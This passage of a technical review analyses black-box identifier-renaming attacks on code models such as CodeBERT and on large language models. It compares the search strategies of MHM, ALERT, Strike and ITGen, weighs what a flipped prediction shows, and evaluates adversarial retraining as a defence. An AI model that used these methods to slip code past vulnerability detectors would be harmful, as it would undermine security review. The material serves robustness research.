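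The results on vulnerability detection are also suspicious because the failures of MHM and beam search look almost independent. With code-based names, MHM succeeded on 65.95% of programs and beam search on 67.09%, and together they fooled the models on 85.17%, the highest rate of any pair. If their failures were independent, the combined rate would be 88.8%. But if one search fails on a program, another that uses the same names should usually fail too. On authorship attribution, adding MHM to beam search raised the rate only from 64.75% to 65.06%. The runs for vulnerability detection may have covered different programs, or one implementation may have handled one of the two labels badly.

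Even with vulnerability detection excluded, pairing RNNS with genetic search gained an average of 5.5 points over genetic search alone. Wen and colleagues give no query counts for the pairs. If both searches ran on every program, the pair would take about 1,880 queries per program, 5.5 times as many as greedy search. Running genetic search only on the programs where RNNS failed would take fewer.

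The pairs also give a rough idea of how often greedy search gets stuck. With token-based names, genetic search and CodeAttack together fooled the models on 63.16% of programs in authorship attribution and 61.35% in problem classification. Greedy search fooled them on about 52% in each task. So in at least a fifth of its failures on these tasks, the lists contained a combination that worked but greedy search missed it. For the remaining programs, either no such combination exists or neither search found it. An experimenter could settle this for programs with two variables by trying all 960 combinations.

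### Strike's search over all remaining variables

Strike, the 2026 attack whose names come from dissimilar programs, uses the unranked greedy search described earlier, which makes the best single renaming in each round. For V variables with K names each, the most queries a failed attack can take is

K · V(V + 1) / 2

which gives the earlier figure of 450 for 5 variables with 30 names each. The ceiling grows with the square of the number of variables, so ten variables would take up to 1,650 queries, compared with 300 for greedy search without the ranking.

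Because it tests all the variables, the attack can order its changes by how much damage real names do. In the earlier example, if renaming only `b` to `y` gives 0.65, Strike would make that change first, then find `z` and succeed. If that change alone gives only 0.85, Strike would start with `x` and fail as greedy search does, because it never renames a variable twice.

Strike also accepts a renaming that doesn't lower the probability, and stops only after two such moves in a row. Suppose the current probability is 0.60 and two variables remain. The best name for one gives 0.62 and the best name for the other gives 0.63, but both together give 0.45. A search that stopped at the first round without improvement would miss this pair. Strike makes the first change, and in the next round the second change lowers the probability to 0.45 and flips the label. The two-move limit also saves queries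 on programs that resist the attack. If neither of the first two renamings helps in the 5-variable illustration, Strike stops after 150 + 120 = 270 queries instead of 450.

*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* tests Strike against CodeBERT, CodeT5 and CodeGPT. On clone detection, Strike succeeded on 35.50% of programs on average, ALERT on 17.85% and BeamAttack on 14.16%. On code summarization, where success means that the BLEU score falls to zero, the rates were 73.51% for Strike, 48.44% for ALERT and 37.26% for BeamAttack. On vulnerability detection, Strike averaged 98.54%, while ALERT's rate ranged from 50.49% to 76.36% depending on the model.

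It is unclear which programs the vulnerability results cover. The paper names the dataset as Juliet, a suite of C test cases, but its split sizes and CodeBERT's accuracy of 63.76% are identical to those Yang and colleagues report for Devign.

These comparisons also don't isolate renaming. Before it renames anything, Strike uses a language model to insert harmless extra lines, rewrite loops and conditions, and reorder independent statements. Renaming starts from the most damaging version this produces. An ablation separates the two stages, with averages over the three tasks:

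| Victim | Full Strike | Renaming only | Structural edits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 76.95% | 63.04% | 28.89% |
| CodeGPT | 65.86% | 53.23% | 29.31% |
| CodeT5 | 64.74% | 48.38% | 37.52% |
| Average | 69.18% | 54.88% | 31.91% |

Adding structural edits to renaming gains Strike about 14 points. Its renaming stage alone was about 12 points ahead of ALERT, which averaged about 43% over the same models and tasks. Renaming alone was also more effective than structural edits alone against every victim model.

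The 12 points can't all be credited to the search, because Strike also takes its names from real code and renames functions, which probably matters a great deal on summarization. Running Strike's search on ALERT's candidate lists, with function names left alone, would show how much the wider search contributes.

Against CodeBERT, Strike's two stages together averaged 906 queries per program on clone detection, 1,505 on vulnerability detection and 155 on summarization. Strike used fewer queries than ALERT on clone detection and summarization but more on vulnerability detection, where its success rate was highest.

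### Predicting the next renaming from failed ones

Greedy search keeps the best name for each variable and discards the results for the other names it tried. *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* (Huang, Sun and Yan, 2025) introduced ITGen, an attack that uses those results to choose its next query. ITGen represents each altered program as a string of bits and searches with Bayesian optimization, a method for finding a good solution using few tests.

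In general, Bayesian optimization works in a loop:

1. The attacker queries the victim model on a few altered programs.
2. The attacker fits a cheap statistical model, called a surrogate, that predicts the true label's probability for untested combinations of names and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. The attacker queries the victim on the combination that looks most worth testing, either because the surrogate predicts a low probability or because the prediction is very uncertain.
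4. The attacker adds the result to the data and fits the surrogate again.

Only steps 1 and 3 query the victim model. The surrogate can compare thousands of combinations without querying it, and the attack can return to a name that earlier looked second best.

In the example with `a` and `b`, three bits could record whether `x`, `z` and `y` are present. The program with `x` and `y` is 101, and the one with `z` and `y` is 011. After greedy search's three queries, the attacker knows that `y` lowered the probability by 0.10 when `x` was present. A surrogate that adds up the effects of names would predict 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 for 011, far from the true 0.40. This prediction makes the combination look unpromising, so the attack would have to test it because the prediction is uncertain.

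This is harder in a real program, where nearly all of the millions of combinations are untested and uncertain. Bayesian optimization saves queries only if results for some combinations help predict others. If each pair of names interacts differently, the surrogate can learn little about untested combinations from the tested ones.

On nine models, Huang and colleagues found that ITGen improved the average success rate by 47.98% over ALERT and 69.70% over BeamAttack, apparently in relative terms. Strike reports a smaller advantage for ITGen on clone detection, where it succeeded on 20.65% of programs, a relative improvement of 16% over ALERT and 46% over BeamAttack. It also used fewer queries than either of them, whereas ALERT's genetic stage and beam search both raised success by using more.

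Both sets of results also imply that BeamAttack did worse than ALERT, although it had beaten ALERT in every setting in the study that introduced it. The Strike experiments used BeamAttack's released code with its default settings, so its fixed order of statement types may not have suited the victim models.

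## What a successful renaming shows about the model

Researchers often take a successful renaming as evidence that a classifier relies on names instead of on what the program does. Written out, the argument is:

1. Renaming the variable doesn't change the program's behaviour.
2. The correct label depends only on behaviour, so it doesn't change either.
3. The model's prediction changed.
4. The model therefore relied on the name.

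The attacker sees the changed prediction directly, and the renaming rules almost always preserve the program's behaviour. One exception is in Python, where a caller can pass an argument by its parameter name, so renaming the parameter may break code outside the snippet. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, exclude cases where a name can affect the program's run-time behaviour. The other two steps are less certain.

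### Whether the correct label stays the same

In clone detection and problem classification, the correct label depends only on what the program does, but in authorship attribution, names are legitimate evidence. If one contestant always calls the upper limit of a loop `nax` and nobody else does, a classifier should use that habit to identify them. If an attacker replaces `nax` with another contestant's favourite name, the true author is the same, but the evidence now points to someone else and might also fool a human expert. A successful attack on this task therefore shows that authorship is easy to disguise, but doesn't show that the model learned the wrong thing.

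Vulnerability detection is less clear because a function's safety can depend on code outside the snippet. A function that copies `len` bytes may be safe if every caller checks the length first, and a parameter named `checked_len` is weak evidence that they do. Shen and colleagues note that models may use names as evidence about this missing code, although the snippet can't confirm what the names suggest. A classifier could therefore reasonably give `checked_len` and `user_len` different probabilities. This wouldn't justify a different answer when `extradata` becomes `extadata`.

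### When the model was barely right

The vulnerability detectors are only about 64% accurate, so many of their correct answers may be right by chance. Suppose a two-class model reliably classifies some programs and picks one of the two labels at random for the rest. To reach 64% accuracy, it would have to classify 28% of the programs reliably and get another 36% right by chance, so 56% of its correct answers would be due to chance. For a clone detector with 93.68% accuracy, the same calculation gives 7%.

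Real classifiers don't divide programs so neatly, but attack success rates cover only correct predictions, including all those that were correct by luck. A small change in probability can be enough to flip these lucky predictions. In the logged ALERT attack, a total drop of 0.12 in probability flipped the label.

Wen and colleagues included a baseline that shows how little effort some flips take. It renames variables to random strings without any guided search, using about eight queries per program on average. These are its success rates:

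| Task | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 17.11% | 31.07% | 53.73% |
| Authorship attribution | 23.85% | 34.34% | 50.49% |
| Problem classification | 20.54% | 15.02% | 61.08% |
| Clone detection | 2.61% | 2.49% | 1.94% |

CodeT5 classifies 92.07% of programs correctly in a task with 250 classes, which it couldn't do by guessing, yet random renaming fooled it on 61.08% of them. Low accuracy therefore can't fully explain why renaming succeeds. This result is much better evidence of sensitivity to names than a flipped vulnerability prediction. Researchers could make the vulnerability results more informative by reporting the attack's success separately for programs that the model had classified with high confidence.

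Success rates also leave out the programs on which renaming corrects a mistake. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two language models that write formal checks for hardware designs. Renaming identifiers lowered overall accuracy by 1.0 point for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and raised it by 9.8 points for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. Yet the models lost 10.2% and 19.5%, respectively, of the behaviours they had originally got right. An attack success rate would count only these losses. If renaming corrects about as many of a vulnerability detector's predictions as it spoils, the detector is probably just unstable.

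### Whether the name caused the change

A model may also change its answer after an edit that changes no names. In the hardware experiment, adding parentheses that didn't change the meaning made the two models lose 21.8% and 27.0% of their correct behaviours, more than renaming did.

This matters especially for greedy attacks, which try many edits and keep the most damaging. A fair control would run the same search with an equal number of harmless edits that don't touch names, such as extra parentheses. If renaming flipped many more predictions, the names would probably be responsible. In Strike's ablation, renaming alone succeeded more often than structural edits alone, which suggests that names are responsible, but the two stages didn't have equal numbers of attempts.

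Even when the new name causes the flip, the original prediction may have depended little on the old one. A new name can mislead the model even if hiding the old name changes nothing, as in the earlier example of renaming `x` to `secret`. In that case, the flip shows that a misleading name can outweigh the code.

Shen and colleagues separate these effects by giving each program several sets of names: similar ones, placeholders such as `var0`, and names from an unrelated program. They check whether the model's output moves towards the meaning of the borrowed names. If a sorting function has names from file-handling code and the model describes it as opening files, general instability is an unlikely explanation.

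CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and several larger models generally performed worse on tasks such as code summarization and code search as the names became less informative and then misleading, and their outputs often followed the misleading names. The effect was smaller when the models had to infer a variable's type and the nearby code was enough to determine it. These results are stronger evidence that the models rely on names than a flipped label is, and they suggest that this reliance varies with the other evidence available.

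Models can also retain a lot of information that doesn't come from names. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) tested how well a simple classifier could identify a variable's role from a language model's internal representations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, neutral renaming lowered the scores by 0.006 to 0.017, leaving them between 0.878 and 0.887. The score of a comparison method that used only the name fell from 0.602 to 0.492, about chance. However, a model may represent a variable's role without using that information to predict a label.

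### What a failed attack shows

Some researchers also infer the reverse, that stable predictions show real understanding. *LLMxCPG* (2025), which presents a vulnerability detector, treats robustness to such rewrites as a sign that a model has learned the underlying vulnerability patterns. Its renaming test gives function parameters random names.

Withstanding random renaming is weak evidence of robustness, because other names might still succeed. Random renaming fooled the clone detectors in the table on only about 2% of programs, but RNNS, which uses names from real code, fooled similar detectors on about 40% to 47%. A failed greedy attack is not much stronger evidence, since a wider search or different names may still succeed. An attack's success rate is therefore only a lower bound on the share of programs for which some renaming could change the model's prediction.

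A developer can guarantee robustness to renaming more directly by changing the local variables to `var0`, `var1` and so on, in order of first appearance, before the classifier receives the program. Every valid renaming then produces the same input, so an attack that changes only those names can't succeed. But the classifier loses any useful information the names contained. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) instead builds the invariance into the Transformer.

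### Retraining on attacked programs

A more common defence is to add attacked programs to the training data. Yang and colleagues ran ALERT on the training programs that their models classified correctly. For each program, they added the first altered version that fooled the model or, if none did, the one that lowered the model's confidence most. They then fine-tuned the models on the enlarged dataset and tested them on the adversarial examples from their earlier attacks.

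By definition, the original models had misclassified all of these examples. After retraining, CodeBERT classified 87.59% of them correctly and GraphCodeBERT 92.32%. The rates for MHM's examples were lower, at 67.89% and 75.93%, although MHM had used the same candidate names.

Comparing these results with 0% exaggerates the benefit, because an adversarial example is fitted to one model. When Wen and colleagues tried examples made for one model on other models, only about 24% to 33% worked on average, depending on the attack. A model without any special training might therefore classify around 70% of ALERT's old examples correctly. A better baseline would be a model retrained on the original data with a different random seed.

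Old examples also can't show whether an attacker could find new ones. Suppose a classifier fails when `buffer` becomes `queue`. Retraining corrects that error, but the model now fails when `buffer` becomes `fifo`. The retrained model passes a test on the old example, but a fresh attack finds the new error. Fresh attacks matter more for security because they measure how easily an attacker can find errors beyond those the developer has fixed.

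Wen and colleagues measured both. They split the test programs in half, used successful adversarial examples from one half for retraining, and kept the other half for evaluation. The table shows averages over three models and four tasks:

| Attack and names | Success before retraining | Old examples after retraining | Fresh attack after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, token-based | 46.3% | 22.8% | 39.0% |
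| Greedy, code-based | 51.5% | 23.2% | 43.2% |
| ALERT, token-based | 49.0% | 21.6% | 38.9% |
| Genetic, code-based | 54.1% | 22.6% | 43.2% |
| MHM, token-based | 37.8% | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| RNNS, token-based | 46.6% | 24.4% | 35.0% |

The figures for old examples are probably percentages of those examples rather than of all correctly classified programs. For random renaming on clone detection, the figure rose by 21.92 points after retraining, from about 2%. This rise would be impossible if both rates covered the same programs, because every old example had already fooled the original model. If this reading is right, the retrained models classified about three-quarters of the old examples correctly, and the headline improvement of 26.94 points with code-based names would come from subtracting two rates with different denominators.

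In the fresh attacks, which allow a more direct comparison, the average success rate across seven searches and both kinds of names fell only from 48.3% to 39.0% after retraining. Wen and colleagues report an overall average of 37.09% after retraining, which apparently includes random renaming. On vulnerability detection, greedy search with token-based names succeeded on 62.43% of programs, slightly more than before retraining.

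Even this modest benefit may be overstated. The retrained models gained about 22 points of clean accuracy on authorship attribution and 14 to 19 points on vulnerability detection. Adding renamed programs shouldn't help nearly that much, so some of the evaluation programs may have been in the retraining data.

Zhang and colleagues ran fresh attacks on the CodeBERT models that Yang and colleagues had retrained. Here are the results beside their success rates on ordinary CodeBERT classifiers:

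| Task | RNNS, ordinary → retrained | MHM, ordinary → retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 46.50% → 12.90% | 39.66% → 28.17% |
| Authorship attribution | 73.39% → 51.88% | 64.70% → 43.26% |
| Vulnerability detection | 69.18% → 95.37% | 50.51% → 92.23% |

Retraining seems to have helped on two tasks, although the authorship comparison is rough because the two teams' original classifiers differed in accuracy. But the vulnerability detector became much easier to fool. It had classified 88.11% of ALERT's old examples correctly, yet RNNS fooled it on 95.37% of programs with an average of 282 queries. RNNS's use of names from real code can't be the whole reason, since it also used them against the clone detector. Retraining may have made an already weak classifier less stable. Neither paper reports the retrained detector's clean accuracy, which would help to show whether it still worked.

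Zhang and colleagues got better results when they retrained CodeBERT on RNNS's examples with *contrastive learning*, which generally trains a model to give similar vectors to a program and its altered version, and dissimilar vectors to different programs.

| Task | Clean accuracy | RNNS | MHM | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 82.57% → 90.62% | 73.39% → 19.81% | 64.70% → 23.58% | 34.98% → 14.28% |
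| Vulnerability detection | 63.76% → 65.14% | 69.18% → 40.46% | 50.51% → 23.69% | 52.29% → 24.53% |
| Java250 | 96.91% → 97.63% | 75.12% → 19.67% | 74.03% → 6.65% | 50.50% → 42.91% |

All nine success rates fell, and accuracy rose at least slightly. But the protection was uneven. ALERT still fooled the Java250 classifier on 42.91% of programs, perhaps because the names it substitutes differ from the ones used in retraining. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they ran new searches against these models, though they compare the results with their fresh attacks on Yang and colleagues' models. They also didn't try ordinary retraining with RNNS's examples, so the improvement could come from the contrastive method or from the examples.

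### Larger language models

These experiments used small classifiers, so they provide little evidence about how current large models handle renaming. Wen and colleagues also tested their adversarial examples on ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, but with only ten successful examples from authorship attribution for each attack and source model. They asked ChatGPT whether two pieces of code had the same author and allowed only "True" or "False" as answers.

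The most successful attack, genetic search with code-based names, had an average success rate of 42% across the three source models. With 30 programs, the sampling error is about 18 points either way. Some of the rates for individual source models, such as 48%, aren't possible with ten programs, so the actual number of programs is unclear. A model that guessed would also get half of these questions wrong, and Wen and colleagues give no error rate for unaltered pairs.

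Later studies use better tests. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked models to predict what short Python functions return. This avoids the problem with authorship, because the right answer depends only on the program's behaviour, and the problem with weak victims, because the strongest models had near 100% accuracy before the renaming. The researchers replaced all the names with common ones from popular Python projects, chosen without regard to the function.

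After renaming, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.24% to about 76.4%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell only to 98.37%. But GPT-5.2 did equally badly when Spiess and colleagues kept the names and rewrote other parts of the code. It also lost almost 20 points when they changed only the input values. Its drop after renaming therefore doesn't show a particular reliance on names. One possible explanation is that it had partly memorised the published problems. The researchers used the default settings, so the result might also change with a different amount of reasoning.

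Shen and colleagues found that large models' outputs followed misleading names, and that the effect persisted after changes to the prompts and after fine-tuning. However, the larger models they tested were older ones such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that misleading names also increase the number of wrong answers that models give with high confidence, so users can't rely on low confidence to warn them of errors. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that vulnerability detection still degrades under renaming and other harmless rewrites. *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that names still affect the code that AI coding agents write.

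Tests on large models often use a fixed set of renamings instead of searching for the worst one. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for automated program repair, adapts ALERT's approach to natural names but renames only one identifier per program. Such tests estimate how often ordinary differences in naming cause errors, and an attack can cause them much more often. In Wen and colleagues' benchmark, random strings fooled the small classifiers on 26% of programs without a guided search and on 46% with greedy search. Gemini 3 Pro's small drop therefore doesn't show how well it would withstand an attacker trying hundreds of names on each program.
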